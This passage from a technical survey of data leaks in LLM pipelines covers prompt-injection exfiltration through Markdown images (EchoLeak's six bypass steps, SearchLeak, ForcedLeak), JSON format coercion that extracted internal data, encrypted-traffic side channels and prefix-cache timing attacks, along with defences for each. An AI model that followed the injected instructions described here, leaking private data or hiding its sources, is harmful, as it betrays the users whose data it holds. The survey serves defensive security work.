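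Requiring the user to press Enter is a sensible minimum, but many people will probably press it without reading a long prompt. It would be safer to label text from a link as untrusted and block access to private data until the user approves the specific action. The retailer could put this rule in ordinary code if it ever let links fill in the desk's follow-up box. Outsiders already use links that fill in prompts, such as the "summarise" buttons Microsoft found.

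### Images that carry data out

A chat page usually converts the model's reply from Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, into HTML. If the reply includes an image, the browser requests it without waiting for a click. When the image address ends with a customer's phone number, that request sends the number to the server at that address. The server can record the request and return nothing, so the customer sees at most a broken image.

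The best-documented example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security. This assistant answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. The group's own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attack had to get past a separate obstacle at almost every step:

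1. An outsider emails an employee. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection doesn't flag the email, because its instructions appear to address the human recipient and never mention AI.
2. The attacker can't know what the employee will ask Copilot. The email is therefore long and repeats the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence. Retrieval splits it into passages, which makes it more likely that one of them matches the employee's question.
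3. The employee asks a question, and retrieval adds the hostile passage to the context. The instructions make the model choose the most sensitive information there and append it to a web address.
4. Copilot removes outside addresses from ordinary Markdown links and images. But Markdown also has a reference style, which puts the address on a separate line, and the filter doesn't recognise it.
5. The browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page has a content-security policy (CSP), a list of the sources from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server isn't on it.
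6. The list does include Microsoft Teams, which has a function that fetches any address it receives. The image address points to that function, and Teams passes the secret on to the attacker's server.

In the email, the attacker also asks the recipient never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot doesn't cite it as a source. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, instead of Teams, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

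Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The attack still depends on the employee asking a question that retrieves the email. Ravia says the repeated headings got the email retrieved for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

### EchoLeak's fix and the record of exploitation

Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both published details on June 11 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Customers didn't have to install anything.

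Reddy and Gujral briefly describe Microsoft's changes, mentioning an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some cases and the removal of reference-style links and embedded images from incoming material. Removing the links makes the attack harder but can't be enough by itself, because the model can still write a link or image that is only described in words.

No public record shows that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in a June 14, 2025 assessment included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). A copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists exploitation as "No", and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. This is fairly good evidence, because stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, and Microsoft could have checked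 its logs. But these sources don't explain how Microsoft looked for exploitation, and CISA made its assessment only three days after the vulnerability was published.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated the same flaw 7.5. According to the GCVE entry, Microsoft counted harm beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data, and the US database counted neither.

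EchoLeak's contribution was to combine several bypasses so that the victim no longer had to open or click on anything hostile. Reddy and Gujral argue that it established prompt injection as a practical vulnerability, whereas earlier attacks were largely theoretical. That seems overstated, since EchoLeak was itself a demonstration, and Willison describes it as an extended variant of a data theft technique that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

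### Filters that run late and allow-lists that leak

SearchLeak, the June 2026 attack, started from a prefilled link but sent the data out through an image request. Microsoft had a filter that displayed any HTML tags in a reply as plain text, but it ran only after the reply was complete. The page displayed the reply as the model wrote it, so the browser requested the image before the filter ran.

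The content-security policy didn't stop the request either, because it controls which server the browser contacts but not where that server sends the request next. The policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search had a function that fetched any address, including one on an attacker's server. A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's policy still allowed a service that could relay requests this way.

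An allow-list can also become outdated. Willison describes ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma Security found in Salesforce's AgentForce. The attacker submitted instructions through a web form for potential customers. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted sites, but one domain on its list had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received data about sales leads in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on the links its agent can produce.

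### Raw JSON that exposes internal data

A reply can reveal something useful without any image or link. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the security company Quarkslab on a test of a customer's support assistant. The system prompt contained a rule against discussing the assistant's own workings. The testers tried 129 times to get around it, using methods including disguised questions, invented debugging records and fake tool results, but every attempt failed.

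They then stopped asking for information about the assistant and asked for ordinary answers in a particular format, an approach El Yadini calls format coercion. Attempt 131 produced the first leak. When the assistant had to use raw JSON instead of prose to answer a question about a claim, it returned internal data from the tool it had used. Further requests exposed the names of its agents, the arguments of its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures for support staff with their metadata, but the system prompt never leaked.

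The rule probably failed because a request for JSON doesn't look like a question about the assistant. Such requests are also normal in a pipeline, since the next stage often needs JSON.

To keep the customer's details confidential, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer. The assistant has a router, five agents, four tools and four internal documents, and its web interface returns the model's output unchanged. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini because the testers didn't know which model the customer used. El Yadini acknowledges that the demonstration shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeded in the original test.

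The one success came after 130 failures, so a tester who had stopped after 100 attempts would have reported that the assistant kept its internal data private. The attempts used different methods, so the success rate can't be taken as 1 in 131. The testers used automated tools to send many prompts, then repeated the promising ones by hand in new sessions. A model can invent plausible JSON, but unusual field names and documents are more likely to be real if the same ones appear in several new sessions.

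This data is useful to an attacker even if it contains no customer records. In the support desk, the classifier's output would show which wording gets past it, and the tool arguments would show what a refund request has to contain.

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only fix that holds, and is right that rules in the system prompt don't. But keeping private data out of the main model call's context is better than filtering. The call can't reveal a classifier's output or a staff document that isn't in its context. The support desk could keep the classifier's output in ordinary code and retrieve only documents that the current customer may read. Filtering would then cover what remains, such as tool results that the model needs.

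### Traffic aimed at somebody else's website

In January 2025, security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported that an attacker could use OpenAI's servers to flood a website with requests. ChatGPT had an interface that accepted a list of web addresses and sent a crawler, a program that fetches pages, to each one. An attacker could submit a long list of addresses that all led to the same site. CyberInsider reports that the attacker didn't need an account, and that the victim would see the traffic coming from OpenAI's servers, not from the attacker.

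Claburn, writing in The Register, says that one request to OpenAI could become between 20 and 5,000 or more requests to the victim. The amplification factor is the number of requests that reach the victim divided by the number the attacker sends:

$$A = \frac{5{,}000}{1} = 5{,}000$$

An attacker who sent ten such lists a second could therefore cause 50,000 requests a second, if OpenAI's crawler could work that fast.

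The factor is different when measured in data. If each address is 60 characters long, the attacker sends about 300 kilobytes for a list of 5,000. If the victim's server answers each request with a 100-kilobyte page, it sends 500 megabytes, about 1,700 times as much as the attacker. Claburn notes that the flood might not bring down a particular site. A small shop is more vulnerable than a large company with spare capacity.

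The AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces Flesch's advisory, which gives his own severity rating of 8.6 out of 10. OpenAI had not acknowledged the problem when Claburn wrote about it. According to CyberInsider, OpenAI and Microsoft didn't respond to Flesch's reports.

The flaw was in ordinary code, and the attack as described doesn't require the model to follow a hostile instruction. According to BeyondMachines, the interface didn't limit the length of the list, remove duplicates or restrict how many connections it made to one site. Removing exact duplicates would not have been enough because, as Link11 points out, addresses that look different can still lead to the same website. The interface has to limit requests by destination. With a limit of ten per site, the list of 5,000 would produce ten requests and about one megabyte of pages.

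The support desk could have the same fault if it created a preview for every link in a complaint. A customer could then make it send many requests to another shop's website by emailing a long list of links to that site, without injecting any instructions.

### Defences against each form of reflection

These defences work at different points, so a measure that stops one form of reflection can be useless against another. The table gives the likely effect of each defence when it works as intended.

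| Defence | Prefilled prompt | Content in the browser | Internal data in the reply | Traffic to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output encoding | Doesn't stop the prompt | Stops scripts, and images if the page shows only plain text | No protection | No protection |
| Content-security policy | No protection if the data leaves through the assistant's servers | Blocks unlisted sources, but allowed sites may relay data | No protection | No protection against a server-side crawler |
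| Blocking remote images | Same limit as above | Stops automatic image requests but leaves links | No protection | No protection against a server-side crawler |
| Output filtering | Can catch some private data | Depends on format and timing | Useful if it permits only approved fields | No protection |
| Limits on outgoing requests | Can stop data leaving through a fetch tool | Must also cover the browser and any relay | No protection | The main defence |

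Output encoding is easy for a chat page if replies contain only plain text. It's harder if they need formatting, because the page has to turn some of the model's characters into HTML. The program should then permit a short list of harmless elements, such as paragraphs and bold type, and encode everything else. Microsoft's filter used a blocklist instead and missed reference-style Markdown. The program also has to apply these rules to each piece of the reply before the browser displays it, as Varonis recommends after SearchLeak.

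Blocking remote images seems the most effective single measure against image leaks. The retailer could still show photographs of its kettles if the model output a product number and ordinary code checked it and chose a picture from the retailer's own server. A content-security policy that permits images only from that server would add a second barrier, as long as the server doesn't fetch outside addresses on request. Neither measure stops a customer from clicking a hostile link, so the program should also build links itself or remove them. Even with a plain-text reply, an attacker could direct the customer to call a fraudster's phone number.

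Output filters work best when they allow only known content instead of searching for secrets. The support desk's reply stage could pass on only the field that contains the message to the customer and discard the refund request and any unexpected fields. It would still have to check the message, because the model could copy internal data into it. A search for classifier labels or document identifiers would catch verbatim leaks like Quarkslab's, but would probably miss the same information if it were paraphrased or encoded in base64.

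Limits on outgoing requests have to restrict what an address contains as well as where it leads. Willison describes a rule in Anthropic's web fetch tool that lets Claude fetch only addresses that already appear in the conversation, not ones it has composed. This would stop the usual trick of appending private data to an address, though Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

Part of that risk is that the choice of address can carry information. A hostile page could list 26 addresses, one for each letter, with an instruction to fetch the one that matches the first letter of the customer's surname. Each choice would reveal up to

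$$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}$$

which is one letter. With a limit of five fetches, such a list could reveal five letters, and a longer list could reveal more.

A list of permitted domains reduces this risk, but the defaults need checking. Willison reports that the default list in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in browser agent, included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests. For the support desk, it is better to give the main model call no general web access, because it can handle a refund using only the retailer's records and the payment service.

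## What encrypted traffic reveals about prompts and replies

A pipeline that never contacts an attacker's server still sends its replies across a network. The support desk's website encrypts this traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard method on the web, so someone watching the network can't read it. But they can usually see each message's size and arrival time, which can be enough to guess what a chatbot conversation is about.

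The observer has to be somewhere between the customer and the server, for example on the same Wi-Fi network, at the internet provider or in a government agency that monitors the provider. (Another customer of the same model service may learn things without seeing anyone else's traffic, from how quickly the service answers their own requests.)

### Streaming and message sizes

A model can take many seconds to finish a reply, so most chat services send each token to the browser as soon as the model produces it. Developers call this streaming. An observer therefore sees a long series of small messages, often one for each token, instead of one large message per reply.

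TLS hides what a message contains but adds only a small constant $C$ to its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

Suppose the support desk's reply begins "Your refund is". The three tokens have 4, 7 and 3 characters, because the second and third include the space before the word. If the encryption and the labels around each token add 100 bytes, the observer sees messages of 104, 107 and 103 bytes, and subtracting 100 gives the token lengths. The observer can find this overhead by using the service as an ordinary customer and comparing the message sizes with the text. Some services resend the whole reply so far with every token, which would give 104, 111 and 114 bytes here. The increases, 7 and 3, are the lengths of the second and third tokens.

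A huge number of texts can share the same sequence of token lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. By the paper's noun counts, that sentence has nearly 800,000 possible versions. An attacker who knows the token lengths therefore also needs to know what the assistant is likely to write.

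### The 2024 token-length attack

Weiss and colleagues trained two language models on a public collection of GPT-4's replies to translate token lengths into English. One translates the first segment of a reply, roughly a sentence, and the other translates each later segment, using the previous segment's translation as context. They found the boundaries between segments by looking for tokens one character long, which are nearly always punctuation.

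They tested the models on 10,000 replies and scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the original's, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Text recovered | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Exact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, but both figures cover only first segments. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites 27% and 53% for the same attack. First segments are easier to reconstruct because assistants begin many replies with stock phrases. An attacker could therefore read the opening of a reply fairly often, but almost never the whole reply.

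The threshold of 0.5 is also generous. In one case counted as a success, the original said that certain foods can help with "mental focus and productivity", and the guess was "weight loss and inflammation". Someone reading the guess would learn that the customer had asked about food and health, but would be misled about which health problem the customer had.

On traffic captured from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, between 18% and 53% of first segments passed the threshold. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack, trained only on GPT-4's replies, also worked on Microsoft's Copilot. When the researchers trained it on ordinary web text instead, success on the test replies fell to 5%, so the attack depends heavily on training text written in an assistant's style.

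The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies. Cloudflare, which hosts models for other developers, responded by adding a string of random length to every streamed token. OpenAI later padded the messages of its chat website, but its API still leaked token sizes when McDonald and Bar Or tested it in 2025.

### Recognising one topic among many

McDonald and Bar Or tried to recognise a sensitive topic without recovering any text. They chose the legality of money laundering, wrote 100 versions of the question with a model's help and sent each version 100 times. For background traffic, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages in the replies, keeping a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing. They repeated this for 28 models.

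Their score is the area under a curve of precision against recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% on this data. With the best classifier for each model, 17 of the 28 scored above 97%. (The paper's text puts 17 models above 98%, but its table shows 13 at 98% or more.)

The table below gives results for one type of classifier, a neural network for sequences. The last two columns instead estimate the precision of the best classifier for each model if about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. All figures are percentages.

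| Model and provider | Sizes only | Timing only | Both | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0 | 64.3 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.3 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99.0 | 63.5 | 99.1 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 81.4 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
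| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 78.3 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Message sizes revealed much more than timing on the most vulnerable services. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message and Claude 3 Haiku about 6, which probably explains why sizes alone were less useful against those two. But grouping tokens wasn't a reliable protection, since the attack still scored 99% on Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent more than 4 tokens per message.

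### Why a score of 99% can mean mostly false alarms

Rare targets cause the same problem here as they did for PIShield on the support desk's emails. If an internet provider monitors a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, and its classifier flags 99% of those and 1% of the others, about 99 in 100 alarms are false. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations on the topic, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

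$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When target conversations make up a tiny share $\pi$ of traffic, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate $f$. An attacker can lower $f$ by flagging only the clearest cases, but this also lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or report that the attack reached 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models, so an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

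That claim goes further than the data can support. The published percentages fit a test set of about 2,343 background questions, a fifth of the total. With one false alarm among them, precision at 50% recall would be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 10{,}000/2{,}343} \approx 10.5\%$$

which is the figure reported for Qwen2.5 Plus and three other models. At 20% recall, a single false alarm would have cut precision from 100% to about 4.5%. So "100%" means that none of roughly 2,300 unrelated questions triggered an alarm, which is too few to show what would happen with 10,000 for every target. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading because they extrapolated these figures.

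The task may also have been easier than real surveillance, because the target questions were all similar and many would get nearly the same answer. Background questions about tax evasion or bank fraud would have been a harder test than random ones from Quora.

Repeated observation helps the attacker, though. In the example above, each alarm multiplies the odds that a person is asking about money laundering by 99. One alarm raises them from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and a second raises them to roughly even. This assumes that people interested in the topic ask about it repeatedly and that the alarms are independent, which would not hold for a tax lawyer whose questions set off false alarms every day.

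### Claims to recover whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, claim to recover both the user's prompt and the reply, with an average success rate of 95%. Their attacker knows which application the victim is using and can use it too. Before the attack, the attacker sends the application 5,000 to 10,000 questions on the expected subjects and records the text and traffic of each conversation.

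When the victim's traffic arrives, the attack has four steps:

1. A classifier guesses the topic from the traffic.
2. A search finds recorded conversations on that topic with similar traffic.
3. A local model uses these as examples and writes a reply, with its tokens restricted to the lengths the attacker observed.
4. A reasoning model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends several guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic matches best and repeats the process up to three times.

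The researchers tested the attack on medical questions that asked the assistant to pick a disease from a list, and on clauses from legal contracts. Each set had ten topics. They attacked 100 conversations from each set on six types of service. They put the cost at $55, excluding about 230 hours of GPU time.

The researchers counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. They measured similarity in characters, words and meaning, and averaged the results for the prompt and the reply. This threshold is very low for conversations that resemble one another. Before any reconstruction, the recorded conversations from step 2 already averaged about 69% on the medical data and 52% on the legal data. An attacker could therefore often meet the threshold by submitting someone else's conversation.

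Topic accuracy measures how much the attack learned about the subject, and character similarity measures how much it learned about the wording. Each table cell gives the medical result, then the legal one.

| Service | Topic identified | Character similarity of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98% / 93% | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's API | 94% / 89% | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's API | 73% / 81% | 0.47 / 0.49 |
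| A chatbot built on GPT | 92% / 89% | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Most similar recorded conversations | – | 0.32 / 0.42 |

For DeepSeek's chatbot, the attacker could name the medical topic almost every time but got less than half of the reply's characters right. In some other cases, similarity reached 0.85 or 0.90, far above the level for the recorded conversations, so the attack recovered a lot of wording from the traffic. Prompts were harder to recover because the observer sees useful detail only in the reply's traffic. Character similarity for legal prompts rose from 0.31 to about 0.45 but stayed below 0.5.

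The attacker knew the likely subjects of these narrow applications in advance. In a larger test with 100 legal topics and 80,000 recorded conversations, the success rates were 98% and 88% on the two GPT-based services, by the same lenient standard. Nobody has shown comparable recovery from an open-ended assistant. A support desk is closer to the tested applications, since anyone can send it thousands of product complaints.

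The results for the chatbot built on GPT also show a problem specific to pipelines. The model provider grouped tokens before sending them to the retailer's application, but the application's website split them up again and sent them to the browser one at a time. Padding or grouping by the provider protects only its connection to the retailer's server, so the retailer has to protect the connection to the customer.

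### Identifying agents and tasks

An agent's traffic has more structure than a single reply because the agent pauses to use tools and then calls the model again. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) uses these patterns to identify which agent a person is using, with an F1 score of 0.866 according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of 276,417 network flows matched with records of what agents were doing, shows bursts of traffic near the start of each action. The bursts could help an observer work out when an agent acts, but they don't by themselves identify which tool it is using. Companies could use the same signals to find agents that their staff run without permission.

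*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traffic reveals the job that a team of agents is doing. The ten kinds of job included fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. A classifier that saw all the traffic between the agents and their model identified the job correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 67% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Timing also reveals quite a lot, since the classifier was still right 54% or 59% of the time without any information about sizes.

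In the same study, accuracy was about 96% to 98% for identifying which of ten models wrote a reply. Recognising the kind of question was harder, and from the reply's traffic alone the classifier chose the right one of six categories 67% of the time (the abstract gives 76.7% for this task).

The test conditions were favourable. The researchers ran the models on their own server, gave the classifier the start and end of each job, and included no jobs from outside the ten categories. When they trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

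Agents may be harder to observe through encrypted traffic than some other software. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) compared them with microservices, the small programs that make up many ordinary web applications. The same method recognised 92% of microservice workflows and 66% of agent workflows, with 11% expected by chance. Agents' choices vary from run to run, which probably makes their traffic less distinctive. The risk to agent pipelines seems to be an existing one that now applies to more sensitive work.

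### Padding, grouping and dummy messages

Providers can add random padding to hide token sizes, send several tokens at once to make sizes and delays less detailed, or insert dummy messages among the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable, and the defences worked less well on it than on most models. They tested padding on Microsoft's service and simulated the other two on traffic from OpenAI's.

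| Defence | Attack score before and after | Delay | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% to 92.9% | Almost none | Higher, depending on the amount of padding |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% | A short wait for each group | Probably slightly lower |
| Dummy messages | 98.1% to 93.3% | Almost none | Typically two to three times as much |
| Whole reply at once | Not tested | The full time to write the reply | Probably slightly lower |
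| Fixed sizes at a fixed rate | Not tested | Depends on the rate | Often much higher |

McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes the present attack impractical, even though the attack still scores 93% with padding in place. Their precision figures support this. Before the fixes, the best attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini had a similar score, 93.4%, but its estimated precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%.

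Random padding leaks information partly because it averages out over many tokens. If a service adds between 0 and 15 random bytes to each token, the length of a single token is hard to guess. But over 100 tokens the padding totals about 750 bytes, usually within 90 bytes either way, so an observer can still estimate the length of the whole reply. Padding also doesn't hide timing. Zhang and colleagues found that with sizes hidden, an attacker could still identify 73% of medical topics from the timing of DeepSeek's API, which produces tokens in uneven groups. With GPT-4o's API, an attacker using timing alone did no better than guessing.

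In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adding more dummy messages made topics harder to identify. With one dummy for every ten real messages, an attacker could still identify the topic with 82% to 98% accuracy. With one dummy for every real message, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Research on websites suggests that defences should cover both sizes and timing. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes how attackers used timing to defeat a fixed-size padding scheme, and sizes and directions to defeat a random-delay scheme. It also describes NetShaper, which adjusts both sizes and timing and puts a mathematical limit on leakage, with overhead that the operator can tune. *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting* (2026) found measurable leakage under every defence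 it tested. Measurable leakage isn't always useful to an attacker, so a builder should ask how many false alarms an observer would have to accept.

### Which providers have acted

McDonald and Bar Or told 28 providers about their attack in June 2025. They report that OpenAI and xAI addressed it that August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI and Microsoft added random-length text to their streamed responses, as Cloudflare had done the year before. Other providers declined to make changes or didn't reply. The test results all predate the fixes, so they don't describe those services today.

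Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, but McDonald and Bar Or think they probably did so for efficiency rather than privacy. Zhang and colleagues observed both grouping and padding on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, and weaker protection on the companies' APIs. Cloudflare was the only company they knew of that claimed to pad API traffic. This conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or's account of OpenAI and Microsoft, possibly because Zhang and colleagues collected their data before those two companies made their changes.

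The simplest protection for the support desk is to send each reply whole instead of streaming it. The retailer's server could wait for the complete reply and pad it to the next multiple of 2,048 bytes, so that most short replies have one of two or three sizes. An approval and a refusal would then usually look alike, although they might still take different amounts of time to write. The customer would wait a few seconds longer for the first word. Waiting would also let an output filter check the whole reply before the browser displays any of it, which Microsoft's filter failed to do in the SearchLeak attack.

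## Leaks inside the model service: shared caches, speculative decoding and intermediaries

Another customer of the same model service can send requests and time the answers. If the service reuses work between customers, the response times may reveal what the support desk recently sent, even if each reply to the desk is sent whole.

### How a prefix cache saves time

A model has to process the whole context before it can write the first token of its reply. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two contexts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, a prefix cache lets the server reuse the first request's results for the second. The server has to recompute everything from the first token that differs, even if the rest of the text is identical.

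The time to first token (TTFT), the delay before the reply starts, is roughly

$$\text{TTFT} = a + c\,(n-k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the context, $k$ is the number already in the cache, and $c$ is the time needed to process one uncached token. The fixed time $a$ covers everything else, such as the network and the wait for a free processor.

Suppose the context has 2,500 tokens, the fixed cost is 150 milliseconds and each uncached token takes 0.2 milliseconds. With an empty cache, the reply starts after 650 milliseconds. With 2,000 tokens cached, it starts after 250, because the server has saved

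$$2{,}000 \times 0.2 = 400 \text{ milliseconds}$$

If a customer sends a 2,000-token text for the first time and the reply starts 400 milliseconds sooner than usual, someone else has probably sent the same opening recently, though the timing doesn't reveal who.

### What an attacker has to guess

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) describe the usual attack as a series of probes. Each probe consists of an opening the attacker already knows, a guess at what comes next and, if necessary, an ending that makes the request valid. A correct guess matches more of the victim's cached text, so the reply starts sooner.

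Guessing one token at a time is harder than it sounds. Every probe shares the known opening, so a correct token saves only 0.2 milliseconds more than a wrong one. If delays typically vary by 20 milliseconds, the attacker would need about

$$\left(\frac{3 \times 20}{0.2}\right)^2 = 90{,}000$$

measurements to see the difference clearly. The server also caches the attacker's own guess, so a second try is fast whether or not the guess was right. The attacker can clear the cache by flooding it with unrelated requests, but that removes the victim's text too.

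A secret is much easier to test when a long, known text follows it. If the support desk's context gave the customer's name first and then 2,000 tokens of published refund policy, a correct guess at the name would save the full 400 milliseconds and a wrong one would save almost nothing. The desk should put the policy first, which also saves money because the server can then reuse the policy for every customer.

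The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how the cache stores text. A five-digit account number takes at most 50 guesses if they can test one digit at a time, but up to 100,000 if all five digits have to match at once. Yan and Zhang note that SGLang keeps cached text in a tree of tokens, while vLLM, another widely used serving program, stores it in blocks. vLLM reuses a block only if the whole block matches.

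Attackers can use a language model to try likely guesses first. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found apparent personal information in 19% to 76% of the prompts in four public datasets. When those details were hidden, a small language model could fill them in for 23% to 53% of those prompts. The researchers take this to suggest that the attack could extract real secrets, but their test involved no timing, and their examples of personal information include Barack Obama's visit to Berlin, which was public. The test shows only that context makes some details easy to guess.

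The realistic attacker has a separate account with the same model service and knows or has guessed the developer's template. Someone who only emails the support desk can't control the start of the model's context, because the template comes first.

### Load, prompt length and cache scope

Pennas and colleagues also measured when the delay is large enough to detect. The difference in response time between cached and uncached requests grew with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and it was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. Faster processors reduced the difference because they recompute text more quickly.

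With a 13-billion-parameter model and openings of up to 500 tokens, cached and uncached requests became hard to tell apart as the server received more requests per second, because the waiting time in $a$ began to vary by more than the time the cache saved. A busy service can't rely on this for protection, though, since an attacker can wait until traffic is low.

The most important condition is the scope of the cache, meaning which accounts' requests can match each other. If each account has its own cache, an attacker can't get a hit from another customer's request, so more precise measurement doesn't help.

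### From the 2025 audit to gateways

In 2025, Gu and colleagues audited commercial model services and showed that response times could reveal whether a service cached prompts and whether its cache held a prompt with a particular opening. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since limited each cache to one account or organisation.

Fahey tested whether that limit still works when customers use a gateway, a company that forwards requests to many model providers. OpenRouter, a popular gateway, normally signs in to each provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation and may let them share a cache.

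Fahey played both victim and attacker, using separate accounts. The victim sent 4,096 tokens of random letters, and the attacker sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens and a different ending. Fahey repeated this 250 times for each of three providers and each way of connecting, between November 12 and December 8, 2025. The table shows the signs of sharing between accounts.

| Provider | Direct connection | OpenRouter's credentials | Customer's own credentials, through OpenRouter |
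|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | None | Every reported count showed a hit | None |
| Fireworks | None | Replies started about 42 ms sooner | None |
| OpenAI | None | 4.8% of requests showed a hit | None |

The last column is good evidence that the shared credentials cause the problem, since those requests also went through OpenRouter.

The three leaks differ a lot in strength. Groq's replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't have to time anything. The bill may reveal the same thing, because providers often charge less for cached tokens (OpenAI takes 90% off for its GPT-5 models). Timing was useless on Groq, where cached requests took longer than uncached ones in one test within a single account.

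The only evidence for Fireworks is timing. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, but it was about 0.01 milliseconds per cached token on a small model (8 billion parameters), a twentieth of the figure in the example above. An attacker could use it to confirm a long guess but would struggle to test a short one.

Fahey counts OpenAI as a third case of sharing, although 4.8% of requests produced hits and the paper's own rule requires more than half. Still, two random strings of that length would never match by accident, so a few requests probably did cross between accounts.

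These tests show that customers shared a cache, but Fahey didn't reconstruct a stranger's prompt. The tests are almost a year old and cover one model per provider. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond to the invitation that followed.

The support desk has the same structure as a gateway because it sends every customer's complaint to the model provider under the retailer's single account. The provider's isolation therefore protects the retailer from other companies but doesn't protect the retailer's customers from one another. The risk is small while the desk writes the prompts itself, but it would grow if the retailer offered a chat box that passed a customer's exact words to the model and showed the reply as it arrived.

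### CacheSolidarity and Mirage compared with full isolation

Full isolation gives each customer a separate cache. It prevents only reuse between customers, which occurs in up to 30% of requests, according to earlier work cited by Pennas and colleagues. It doesn't affect reuse within one customer's requests, which ranges from 9% to 60%. Even so, Yan and Zhang found that isolation raised the median time to first token for ordinary users by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and by several times on smaller models under heavier load.

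CacheSolidarity lets customers share a cache and records who created each entry. When different customers reuse a prompt opening in a suspicious way, it flags that opening and stops further sharing of it. It turns this protection on only when cached and uncached requests take measurably different times. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with isolation.

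That design doesn't guarantee protection. The system can flag a cache hit between customers only after it happens, and that one hit may be enough for an attacker who only wants to know whether anyone has sent a particular document. The decision about when timing is readable could also be wrong, especially if an attacker measures more patiently than the designers expected.

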